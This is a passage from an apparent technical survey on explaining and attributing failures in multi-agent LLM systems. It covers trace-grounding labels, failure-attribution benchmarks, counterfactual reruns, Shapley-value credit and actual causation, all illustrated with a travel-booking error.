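At each step, every requirement gets three binary markers. The behaviour marker is 1 if the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled. The internal-evidence marker is 1 if something the agent wrote supports the requirement, and the external-evidence marker is 1 if something the environment returned supports it. This gives eight possible configurations. The examples below apply the markers to the requirement that the chosen fare is refundable.

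| Behaviour | Internal | External | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Fully grounded | The agent notes that the $395 fare is refundable, the tool's output confirms it, and the agent reports that fare |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Self-grounded | The agent reports a fare as refundable on the strength of its own notes alone |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded | The agent reports the $395 fare straight from the tool's output |
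| 0 | 0 | 0 | Genuine gap | The tool returns no refund conditions, and the agent searches again |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded | The agent reports a fare as refundable with nothing to support it |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Missed internal evidence | The agent has noted that the fare is refundable but searches again |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed external evidence | The tool shows that the fare is refundable, but the agent searches again |
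| 0 | 1 | 1 | Missed recognition | The notes and the tool both show it, and the agent still searches again |

Vineis and colleagues call the first four configurations concordant, because the behaviour fits the evidence, and they call the other four mismatches. At this stage, code assigns the label from the three markers without using the language model.

The message at step 3 is ungrounded. It shows that the search agent treated the requirement as settled, but neither an earlier note in the trace nor the tool's output supports this. The report infers each commitment from the next action, so it files the label under the state after step 2, but the pointer leads to the message. An engineer who searched the report for mismatches would find the false message at once.

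However, a small change to the example would hide it. If the search agent had first written "the $380 fare is refundable" in its reasoning, the internal marker would be 1 and the label would be "self-grounded", which counts as concordant. The same thing can happen one step later, when the orchestrator's approval treats the requirement as settled, because the log by then contains the words "$380, refundable". None of the six observation types is meant for a message between agents. The false report counts as evidence for its own claim whether the engineer files the message as a reflection, which makes the approval self-grounded, or as something the orchestrator received from outside, which makes it externally grounded.

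This isn't surprising, because the scheme describes a single agent. To use it on a team of agents, an engineer should probably give messages their own type and not count them as evidence about anything a tool could confirm. A marker for contrary evidence would also help. At present, a requirement is "open" both when the tool's output didn't include refund information and when it listed the fare as non-refundable, and the second case is far more serious.

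### How closely the reports match the runs

Vineis and colleagues tested the procedure on 548 traces of agents answering questions. The questions came from GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that need several steps and tools, and from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different articles. The researchers built two of the agents, a ReAct agent and one that repeatedly plans, acts and reflects. The remaining traces came from TRAIL, a public dataset of agent traces with annotated errors.

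The baseline gave the same language model the whole trace and asked it directly for a narrative. It failed to produce one for 99 of the 548 traces (18.1%), even with up to 20 attempts at each, while the full procedure never failed. Some of the 99 traces were too long for the free version of the model. The failure rate was 34.5% for the ReAct agent on GAIA and 1% for the same agent on HotpotQA, so a model that accepts longer inputs might avoid many of these failures.

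The more informative test compared the automatic reports for 32 traces with reports of the same kind that a person had built by hand. Fidelity is the share of requirement entries in the human report that the automatic report got entirely right. The last column shows results for a report that the model wrote in a single pass, using the same format.

| Agent | Human-annotated traces | Fidelity of the full procedure | Fidelity of direct prompting |
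|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Plan-and-act | 12 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| TRAIL | 8 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The scores for direct prompting are so low partly because a single wrong marker or pointer makes an entry count as an error. A score of 0.08 therefore doesn't mean that 92% of what the model wrote was false. The score on TRAIL may be lower because its logs mostly contain the agent's reasoning and don't show explicit calls to outside tools, which leaves little external evidence to point to.

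A constrained narrator, a language model that receives only the report, turns it into prose. It may refer only to the requirements, actions and observations listed there. Human raters gave 97% of its narratives a positive overall rating, compared with 31% of those that the model wrote directly from the trace. The figure was 55% when the same narrator worked from a report that the model wrote in one go, so most of the improvement from 55% to 97% comes from the difference between the reports.

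The raters called 73% of the directly prompted narratives complete but found 46% of them plainly unfaithful to the trace. Users would have little reason to doubt these narratives, which show the gap between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

Because human ratings are expensive, Vineis and colleagues also tried a language model as a judge. On faithfulness, the judge and the human agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.63, although the judge compared each narrative with the full procedure's report and the human compared it with the original trace. The judge caught 14 of the 16 narratives that the human found unfaithful. The published percentages imply that it also flagged about 20 that the human had accepted, which is more than half of all those it flagged. Agreement was weaker on overall quality (0.41) and completeness (0.28). The judge gave 83% of the directly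 prompted narratives a positive overall rating, while the human gave only 22% one. The judge could help choose which narratives a person should read, but its ratings of overall quality are too generous to rely on.

The human study covered only 12 different questions, and the paper does not report how much the human annotators agreed with each other. The annotators also built their reports in the same format as the procedure, so the study tests whether the procedure fills in that format correctly but not whether the format captures what matters.

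Even a perfect score would show only that the report is faithful to the trace, not to the model's computation. The behaviour marker at step 3 records that the search agent acted as if the fare were refundable, but the report would be the same whether or not the agent had misread the tool's output. Traces can also be wrong about what happened, as some were in the Hugging Face incident.

### Naming one agent and one step

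Instead of a full report, many engineers just want to know which agent went wrong and at which step, so that they can fix it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started research on automating this kind of failure attribution. It collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems into a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and step in each run, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

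GPT-4o then tried to reproduce the labels. Its best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent, when given the whole log at once, and 14.2% for the step, when given the log one step at a time until it reported a mistake. With the whole log, its step accuracy averaged only 8.7%, worse than the 11.6% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero.

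Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because an agent usually acts more than once. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the fare example, someone who blamed the search itself at step 2 would get credit for naming the search agent.

Chen and colleagues suspected that the logs caused part of the difficulty, because Who&When stores only what the agents produced. They hid different parts of the TraceElephant record from GPT-4o and measured its accuracy each time. In this version of the test, the model could open individual steps and was told the correct answer to the task.

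| What the model could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No prompts, tools or system code | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the agents | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

This is good evidence that inputs matter, because the runs and labels were the same in every row. Chen and colleagues report a 76% improvement in step accuracy, which is the relative increase from 17% to 30%. Even with everything visible, the model identified the wrong step about 70% of the time. Letting it replay the run from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33%.

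Later methods have been more accurate. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, list the best published step accuracies on Who&When as 52% for its automatically generated systems and 28% for its hand-built one. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes irrelevant parts of the trace before giving it to a model, and reports 72.3% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 50.0% in identifying the step across its test data. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how an error spreads from one step to the next, and claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods it compares.

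Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran ten existing methods under one set-up, which allows a fairer comparison than scores from separate papers. They used Who&When and LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 failures that average 156 steps each. Their own method works backwards from the final result through the handoffs between agents, so the model reads mainly the steps that fed into that result. In their main tests it beat the most accurate competitor by only 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points, but used 66–90% fewer tokens. The saving may matter more in practice, since a company with thousands of failed runs pays for every log a model reads.

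### Two definitions of the responsible step

It is tempting to put all these numbers on one scale, but Who&When and TraceElephant define the responsible step differently.

Zhang and colleagues define it by correction. Take a failed run τ and replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, which gives a modified run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The responsible step is the earliest mistake whose correction saves the run:

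t* = min{t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0}.

Chen and colleagues define it by inevitability. The responsible step is the earliest one after which the run can no longer succeed:

t* = min{t : every feasible continuation after step t fails}.

In the fare example, the first definition picks out the search agent's message at step 3. Replacing it with "$395, refundable" would have led to the right purchase, and there was no earlier mistake. The second picks out the booking agent's purchase at step 5. Until then, the orchestrator could have changed its decision or the booking agent could have checked the fare's conditions, but nobody could undo the purchase once it was made. The two definitions lead to sensible repairs that involve different agents. An engineer who follows the first would work on how the search agent reads fares, and one who follows the second would add a check before any payment.

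Each definition also leaves something open. For correction, it is what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues change the later actions to make them correct too, whereas *ReCast* (2026) reruns the system from the corrected step. Suppose the search agent had misspelled the airline's name at step 2 and the tool had still worked. If the system were rerun with the right spelling, the search agent would probably still mix up the fares at step 3, and the run would fail. If the later actions were also corrected, the run would succeed, and a harmless typing error would count as the responsible step. Human annotators probably wouldn't label it that way, but a program that applied the definition literally might.

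It is hard to judge when a failure became inevitable because one must decide which continuations were feasible. A language model could in principle write almost anything, so there is nearly always some continuation in which an agent notices the problem. Chen and colleagues use the agents' roles to decide. In their example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it. They blame the verifier, because the run was recoverable until the verifier failed. By the same reasoning, if the travel system's contract required the orchestrator to check reports, the responsible step would be the approval at step 4, even though the formal definition gives step 5. If no agent had to check anything, one could argue that the failure was already inevitable at step 3.

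By contrast, under the annotation rules of *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, a step can be decisive even if recovery remained theoretically possible. Annotators must choose the point where the failure became established. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step whose correction would have avoided the failure from the earliest point where the run's state went off course, and warns that the two may differ.

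Even people who use the same definition don't always choose the same step. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, the annotators' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. For *TrajAudit* (2026), which studies coding agents, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 on the earliest decisive step. The researchers then tested their labels by correcting the chosen step and resuming the run. They note that a successful rerun wouldn't prove the step was the only cause.

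### Why a score depends on the definition

A hypothetical benchmark contains 100 failed runs. In 60 of them, as in the fare example, an early mistake can still be repaired until a later agent does something irreversible. In the other 40, the early mistake is itself irreversible. A method that always finds the early mistake would score 100% if the labels followed the correction definition and 40% if they followed the inevitability definition, even though its answers would be the same in both cases.

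Naagarajan and Streif observed something similar in real data from customer-service agents, whose failures were mostly omissions in which the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach. No step in such a run makes failure inevitable, so by convention the labels mark the point where the agent gave up. A language-model judge that wasn't told this convention tended to pick an earlier cause, and its accuracy was 41% on one set of airline runs and 5% on another. Telling it the convention raised its accuracy to 85% and 31%. Most of its apparent errors on the first set were therefore disagreements about what to look for.

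A rule that always named the last step did better than the judge. It was right in 88% of the first set and 67% of the second, and in 96% of a set of retail runs. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method improves on the best rule of this kind. By that standard, the best published results on Who&When reflect real skill, since always naming the first step is right in only 16% of the automatically generated runs and always naming the last is right in only 12% of the hand-built ones.

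They also checked how often a failure has a step after which the goal is out of reach. They replayed 596 failures of one agent and found such a step in only 66 (11.1%). The proportion depends on the work the agents do. It was much higher in some other settings, reaching 87.4% for a different model on telecom support tasks. If the travel system had given up without buying anything, the $395 fare would still have been available, so no step would have met the inevitability definition.

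Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimate how likely success still is, rather than asking whether it is possible, by restarting a run many times from different steps. This identifies both the step at which the chance of success falls most and the point after which it stays close to zero. On 47 failed runs of a coding agent, four language-model judges gave 162 labels for the first mistake. Only seven matched the largest fall, and 43 came after the chance of success had settled near zero. The judges included GPT-6 Astra, so the problem isn't confined to older models. It doesn't necessarily mean the judges read the runs badly, because their instructions asked for the earliest mistake, which an agent can often recover from.

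An engineer explaining a single failed run doesn't have to choose one step. To explain the fare, the engineer can say that the false information entered at step 3, that the orchestrator could have caught it at step 4 but didn't, and that the purchase at step 5 made the error permanent. Each claim can have its own pointer, and each suggests a different repair. A benchmark, however, needs a single answer, so anyone who reports a score should state which definition the labels follow and give the judge the same definition.

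## Explaining a system by changing one part and running it again

The claim that the orchestrator could have caught the false report at step 4 is about something that didn't happen, so the log has no record of it. An engineer can test the claim by restoring the system to that step, changing one thing and running it again. This counterfactual rerun can show whether a message influenced its receiver, and it can also explain the outcome of a whole run. For example, the message caused the system to buy the wrong ticket if the system usually doesn't buy that ticket when the message is changed.

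### Running the comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the part to change, such as a message, a tool output, a stored memory or a whole agent, and decide which outcome to compare. Here it is whether the system buys the refundable fare.
2. Restore everything else to its state just before that point, including prompts, memory and the tools' data. Use simulated copies of any tools that act on the outside world, so that the reruns don't buy real tickets.
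3. Make the change and run the system forward many times.
4. Put the original part back in the same place and run the system forward the same number of times. These runs are the control.
5. Compare the two success rates and report the difference with its uncertainty.

Even when the original run failed, the experiment needs a control that reruns it without the change, because an agent may recover by luck on a second try. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this on 62 failed runs by agents that did back-office work for a simulated online shop. They restarted each run from a random step, using the agent's own original action, and 27.7% of the restarted runs succeeded. The rate varies a lot between systems, and in another dataset they cite, unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures.

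The control also has to restart from the same step as the changed runs. When Canale and Soulis restarted the same 62 failures just before the first irreversible action, only 3.5% of the reruns succeeded. Selection explains part of the gap, since they had kept only failures that rarely recovered from that point.

A single rerun of each version therefore proves little. Suppose the travel system buys the refundable fare in 90% of reruns with a corrected message at step 3, and in 30% with the original message, because the orchestrator occasionally opens the tool's output. Even with an effect this large, an engineer who runs each version once will see the corrected run succeed and the original fail only 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). If the correction made no difference and both rates were 30%, the engineer would still see that result 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7).

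Five reruns of each version are often too few to explain one failure. If one version succeeds in all five runs and the other in one, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.048. If the first succeeds in only four, the p-value is 0.21. With 20 reruns of each, 18 successes against 6 is a difference of 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 30 to 77. The research contract for the fare required 18 successes in 20 runs with a correct message, and it should also have required 20 control runs.

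### What to change, and what to do with the later steps

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, implements five kinds of change, each of which answers a different question.

| Change | In the fare example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Resample an action | The search agent writes its report again from the same state | How much did the outcome depend on chance at this step? |
| Replace an action | The engineer substitutes "$395, refundable" | Would a correct report have led to the right purchase? |
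| Replace an observation | The tool returns only the refundable fare | Did the presence of two fares lead to the mix-up? |
| Edit the context | The engineer deletes an old note about the airline | Did the note matter? |
| Swap the model | Another model takes over from step 3 | Would a different model have done better from here? |

Resampling a step and replacing its output can lead to opposite conclusions. If the search agent mixes up these two fares in 5% of its attempts, resampling step 3 will nearly always fix the run. If it mixes them up in 95% of attempts, resampling will change almost nothing, although replacing the message with a corrected one would still fix the run. A small effect under resampling doesn't rule out a step as the cause of a failure, because the agent may make the same mistake every time.

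The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method for teams of agents that holds the history fixed up to one agent's decision, samples alternative messages from that agent and compares what follows. Every alternative starts from the same context, so differences in the earlier conversation can't explain the result.

The engineer must also decide whether to keep the recorded later steps or have the agents produce new ones. If the engineer corrects the message at step 3 but keeps the recorded approval and purchase, the system still buys the $380 fare. The message seems to have had no effect because it influenced the purchase only through the approval. Keeping later steps fixed helps the engineer find out whether one agent influenced another directly or only through a third, but the agents have to act again for the engineer to find out whether a correction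 would have changed the outcome.

Letting them act again creates a problem that Shah describes, which is that resampling an early step also resamples every later step. If the engineer resamples the orchestrator's division of the task at step 1, the search agent writes a new report at step 3 and may get it right, so step 1 looks like a cause of the failure. Shah's solution is to pick the latest step where resampling still has an effect distinguishable from zero. Which step that is depends on the number of reruns. If the orchestrator would check the report in 10% of new attempts at step 4, ten reruns have a 35% chance of containing no check at all, and the engineer would then probably pick step 3 instead. When the engineer replaces an action, a control that replays the original action deals with the problem more directly, because the later steps are resampled in both sets of runs.

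### Replays of language-model agents

Canale and Soulis used this kind of control to test how well 13 language models diagnose failures. Each model read a failed run, chose one step and proposed one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action. Before each continuation, the software replayed the earlier actions and checked that every observation matched the record exactly. It also removed free-text reasons from the proposed action so that the diagnosing model couldn't use them to pass instructions to the agent.

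The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired.

One run shows how much the results depend on which step is changed. An agent handled a customer's late-delivery refunds and then sent an incomplete email at step 43. When seven models rewrote the email, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five in the control. Rewrites by two other models succeeded in four of five. Another two models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none in the control. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed. Three of the five controls succeeded, probably because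 restarting at step 42 let the agent write the email again. The change therefore did harm, but without the control it would have seemed only to have no effect.

A repair that works may also be some distance from the original mistake. In one run, the only recorded fault was an email at step 43, but looking up an order at step 34 helped. Canale and Soulis accept this limit and credit a diagnosis if it leads to an effective intervention, whether or not it identifies the earliest cause.

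Explaining failures afterwards and preventing them are different skills. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it was told that a run had failed, but by only 30.6 points on the same runs when it monitored them in progress and could intervene once. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant gap. The tests used a simulated shop whose software could restore any earlier state, which few companies can do with their live systems.

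*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) applies a more permissive test to single agents. It tries three corrections at each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). It is useful for fixing runs, but gives weaker evidence about causes because it has no control. If an agent recovered without help 27.7% of the time, at least one of three useless corrections would appear to work in 62% of cases.

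On three of their four benchmarks, Bonagiri and colleagues also had a model predict the result of each correction instead of running it. Such predictions can be unreliable. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked language models what would happen if particular agents left a team, then ran the team without them. On PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the models predicted success for teams that failed. Predicting the effect of a corrected step may be easier, but an engineer who has the resources to run the system should do so.

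### A language model that questions a simulator

Explaining a system this way requires choosing which changes to try. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose them. Its method, AXIS, explains the behaviour of vehicles in a driving simulator. Planning algorithms control the vehicles, so the language model is not one of the agents being explained.

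A user might ask why vehicle 0 moved into the left lane. The model receives a written description of the road and the vehicles' movements, and can query the simulator in four ways. It can add a vehicle, remove one, change what a vehicle does at a certain time, or look up what a vehicle was doing. The simulator returns the new movements and measures such as vehicle 0's journey time. The model then drafts an explanation, sends another query, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. In this case, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane when one model removed vehicle 1 or stopped it from merging, so that model's explanation gave vehicle 1's merge as the cause of the lane change.

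Gyevnár and colleagues classify AXIS as counterfactual, post hoc and local. "One run, several agents" would be more informative than "local", because an explanation may involve up to five vehicles.

AXIS was tested on ten driving scenarios with five language models, and compared with the same models explaining the scene without a simulator. Another model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations, with no human raters. It rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against one written by experts, then used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action.

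| Model | Correctness, without and with AXIS | Goal accuracy, without and with | Next-action accuracy, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00, 3.23 | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64, 3.18 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14, 3.59 | 0.45, 0.64 | 0.27, 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 3.59, 4.23 | 0.55, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73, 4.00 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.59, 0.50 |

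Correctness rose for every model, but the comparison favours AXIS. For each question, Gyevnár and colleagues used the AXIS explanation from whichever round the judge had scored highest on correctness and preference. The models averaged about five rounds, and choosing the best of five attempts would raise the score even if the simulator contributed nothing. The improvement in goal prediction is better evidence, because they didn't use it to choose the explanations. But the accuracies have standard errors of about 0.1, so most of the differences for individual models could be due to chance, and next-action accuracy fell for three of the five models. Without any explanation, the judge predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions correctly.

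### Dividing a result among several agents

When one car is removed from the simulator, the other cars can still use the road, but when the search agent is removed, the orchestrator has nothing to approve. Changing one agent at a time is also misleading when agents depend on each other. The wrong purchase required both a false report and an unchecked approval, so correcting either one would prevent it. Each then appears responsible for the entire failure, and their separate effects add up to twice the actual effect.

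The Shapley value, which SHAP uses to divide a prediction among features, can divide a success rate among agents without this double counting. If N is the set of n agents and v(S) is the success rate of group S, agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that doesn't contain i. The weights have a simple interpretation. If the agents join the team one at a time in a random order, φᵢ is the average change in the success rate when agent i joins.

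Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full team's result minus the empty group's.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: an agent that never changes the result gets zero.
- Additivity: if the result is the sum of two separate results, such as the profits from domestic and international bookings, each agent's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

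*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes little because its clone can do its work, so a method that removes agents one at a time gives none of them credit. The Shapley value is symmetric, so it gives each agent and its clone equal shares.

Zhu and colleagues' earlier objection that most groups in a pipeline can't function is a problem for v(S). One workaround is to give a score of zero to every group that can't run, but Lu and colleagues point out that this mixes up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. They measured how evenly the Shapley values were spread in PlanCraft teams with an orchestrator, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. Evenness was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they gave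 agents a different model. Removal concentrated the credit on agents that the system couldn't run without.

The objection is weaker when the parts are optional. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) runs an agent with all 32 combinations of tool use, planning, memory, reasoning and reflection, and calculates each part's exact Shapley value. On HotpotQA questions, planning had a value of −0.029, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to −0.003, so adding it slightly reduced accuracy on average.

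When a system can't run without a part, researchers can replace the part instead of removing it. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, each of which can run on the model under test or on a small default model, Llama3-8b-instruct. All 16 combinations can attempt the tasks, so v(S) is defined for every group. The "empty" group is then the agent with all four modules running on the default model.

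The travel company could do the same by running each of its three agents on a weaker model. Suppose it gets the following success rates, which are always the same whether it uses the real booking agent or its stand-in.

| Real agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Search agent only | 0.40 |
| Orchestrator only | 0.30 |
| Search agent and orchestrator | 0.80 |

The search agent adds 0.20 if it joins before the orchestrator and 0.50 if it joins afterwards. The two orders are equally likely, so its share is the average, 0.35. The orchestrator adds 0.10 or 0.40, for a share of 0.25, and the booking agent gets 0. The shares add up to 0.60, the improvement from 0.20 to 0.80. Replacing one agent at a time in the full team would have given 0.50 for the search agent and 0.40 for the orchestrator, a total of 0.90.

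### What the shares depend on

The choice of stand-in can change the result substantially. Suppose the company replaces the orchestrator's weak stand-in with a slow but careful program that compares every report with the tool's output. The success rate might then be 0.60 with no real agents and 0.90 with only the real search agent. The other two rates stay the same because they involve the real orchestrator. The search agent's share becomes 0.40 and the orchestrator's becomes −0.20, because the company is now comparing the same orchestrator with a better stand-in.

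Shares also depend on what counts as success. Lu and colleagues swapped the models behind the agents in a medical team, and found that the ranking of agents almost reversed when they measured ethical reasoning instead of diagnostic accuracy. Replacing the specialist's model, for example, slightly reduced accuracy but improved the ethics score. They recommend choosing the intervention that matches the decision. A company that wants to know which agent's prompt to improve should measure the effect of better prompts, because an essential agent may have little room for improvement.

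Sampling noise also affects these shares. In the fare example, the difference between the two shares, 0.10, equals the difference between the success rates with only the real search agent (0.40) and only the real orchestrator (0.30). With 100 runs of each, the 95% interval for that difference would be roughly −0.03 to 0.23, so the company couldn't be sure which agent contributed more. Lu and colleagues found that replacing or removing one agent at a time often ranks agents similarly to the Shapley value, using between a twelfth and a half of the tokens. It is therefore a reasonable first step, unless some agents duplicate each other's work.

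Even precise shares don't settle who was responsible for one failed booking. The search agent has the largest share because it usually helps, but in this run it wrote the false report. The booking agent has a share of zero because it does no better than its stand-in, yet its purchase made the mistake permanent. Shares can also be calculated from a single recorded run. To divide credit for a successful run, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) replays it up to the first turn of an agent outside the group, then replaces that agent's outputs with baseline ones while the agents in the group write new messages. If the company applied this method to the failed booking, the shares would still depend on the baseline, and they wouldn't show whether the orchestrator had a duty to check the report.

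### Actual causes in a single run

Actual causation is the study of what caused one particular event. Its simplest test is the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study this test and its alternatives for teams of agents that each see only part of the situation.

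A structural causal model of a run expresses each variable as a function of its causes and some noise. An agent's action is aₜ = g(sₜ, uₜ), where sₜ is the agent's internal state and uₜ is the noise. To find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, researchers change the action, keep every noise term at its value from the real run, and recompute everything that follows.

The but-for test can give strange answers in such a model. In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water, and will use the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. The first poisoning alone fails the test, because without it the assassin would have used the second chance. Saving the victim requires changing the first action and also forcing the assassin to leave the water alone at the second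 chance. The but-for cause therefore includes the assassin's actual decision not to poison the water the second time.

The latest version of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition fixes this by letting us hold other actions at what they actually were. If we hold the second chance at "not poison" and remove the first poisoning, the victim lives, so the first poisoning is a cause. This is the same as freezing a later step in a rerun, and it can count too many actions as causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we hold the poison in the wine, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, even though the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine.

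Triantafyllou and colleagues instead look for a smallest set of actions that would alter the outcome if changed. An action in the set belongs to the cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the altered run. The other actions in the set count as circumstances. Under this definition, the cause includes only the first poisoning in the water example and only the assassin's action in the wine example. The same issue arises for language-model agents, whose messages mostly respond to earlier ones.

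Hana Chockler and Halpern turn causes into degrees of responsibility. An agent's degree is m/k, where k is the number of actions in a cause and its circumstances together, and m is the number of actions in the cause that belong to that agent. If several causes give different values, the agent gets the highest. In the fare example, the false report, the approval and the purchase each pass the but-for test alone, so all three agents have a degree of 1. Unlike Shapley values, these degrees don't divide up a total. If two reviewers had both approved the fare and one approval had been enough, each would have a degree of 1/2.

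Triantafyllou and colleagues object that an agent can lower its degree of responsibility by being ready to repeat its mistake. The assassin who would have tried again gets 1/2, while one who would have tried only once gets 1. Their own method doesn't count an agent's circumstances in its favour, and gives both assassins 1. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, enforcing their requirements on causes changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the method.

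These definitions assume complete knowledge of the causal model and of the noise in the run, as well as finite sets of states and actions. Teams of language-model agents rarely meet these assumptions. Their states are long texts, and the company that hosts the model controls much of the randomness. Shah notes that a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice, although a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed can replay a run exactly. The search for causes also takes a lot of computation because it covers combinations of actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) speeds up the search with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising combinations.

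Knowing every probability still wouldn't be enough to determine what would have happened in a particular run if one part had been different. Suppose the orchestrator approves half of all reports worded one way and half of those worded another way, and in the failed run it received the first wording and approved. If the same noise decides both cases in the same way, it would certainly have approved the second wording too. If separate noise decides each case, the chance is 50%. Both models fit the approval rates perfectly, and no number of reruns can distinguish them, because each rerun draws new noise.

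Reruns can still limit the possible answers. In the earlier example, the success rate was 30% with the original message and 90% with the corrected one. If 100 runs were each tried with both messages under the same noise, 70 would fail with the original and 90 would succeed with the correction. At most 30 of those 90 would have succeeded anyway, so the correction would turn at least 60 of the 70 failures (86%) into successes. That is strong evidence that it would have saved this booking. If the correction raised the success rate only to 50%, it would fix between 20 and 50 of the 70 failures (29–71%). The engineer would then know that a correct message helps on average, but not whether it would have got this traveller a refundable ticket.

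## Testing a taxonomy of explanations on data and on people

The failed booking now has three explanations: a report built from its log, a set of reruns, and a division of credit among the agents. An engineer could label each one and place it in the grid of occasions and parts. The labels are worth having only if other people would choose the same ones and could tell from a label what an explanation is good for. Data can settle both questions, but hardly anyone has collected it for explanations. Researchers who classify agent failures have made some progress on whether people choose the same labels.

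### Purpose and stopping rules

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann set out a widely used procedure in *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems* (2013). The builder first chooses a "meta-characteristic", a broad property that follows from the taxonomy's purpose. Every later distinction must relate to it. If the travel company wants to know which explanation to produce after a bad booking, the meta-characteristic might be the decision an explanation supports. The builder then either groups real examples and names what each group has in common, or proposes categories from theory and looks for examples of each. Most projects need several rounds of both.

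The builder also decides beforehand when to stop. The objective conditions include a representative sample, at least one example in every category, and a last round in which no category was added, merged or split. The subjective conditions are that the taxonomy is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Within one dimension, every item must also fit exactly one category. Because the five families of mechanism that Raza and colleagues propose overlap, they could meet this requirement only if each became a separate yes-or-no question.

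If every round produces new categories, the purpose is probably too broad, and the builder should narrow it to one audience or one decision. The builder should usually remove a category that stays empty. But a builder working alone could satisfy all the objective conditions with categories that nobody else can apply. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) revised the procedure so that builders name the intended users at the start and evaluate the finished taxonomy as a separate step.

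### Collecting explanations to sort

The sample of explanations should come from systems that differ in ways the categories depend on. It should cover both fixed workflows and orchestrators that create subtasks, and both teams of agents that share a memory and teams that only exchange messages. It should also include explanations that engineers wrote at work, because examples from papers tend to be clear-cut.

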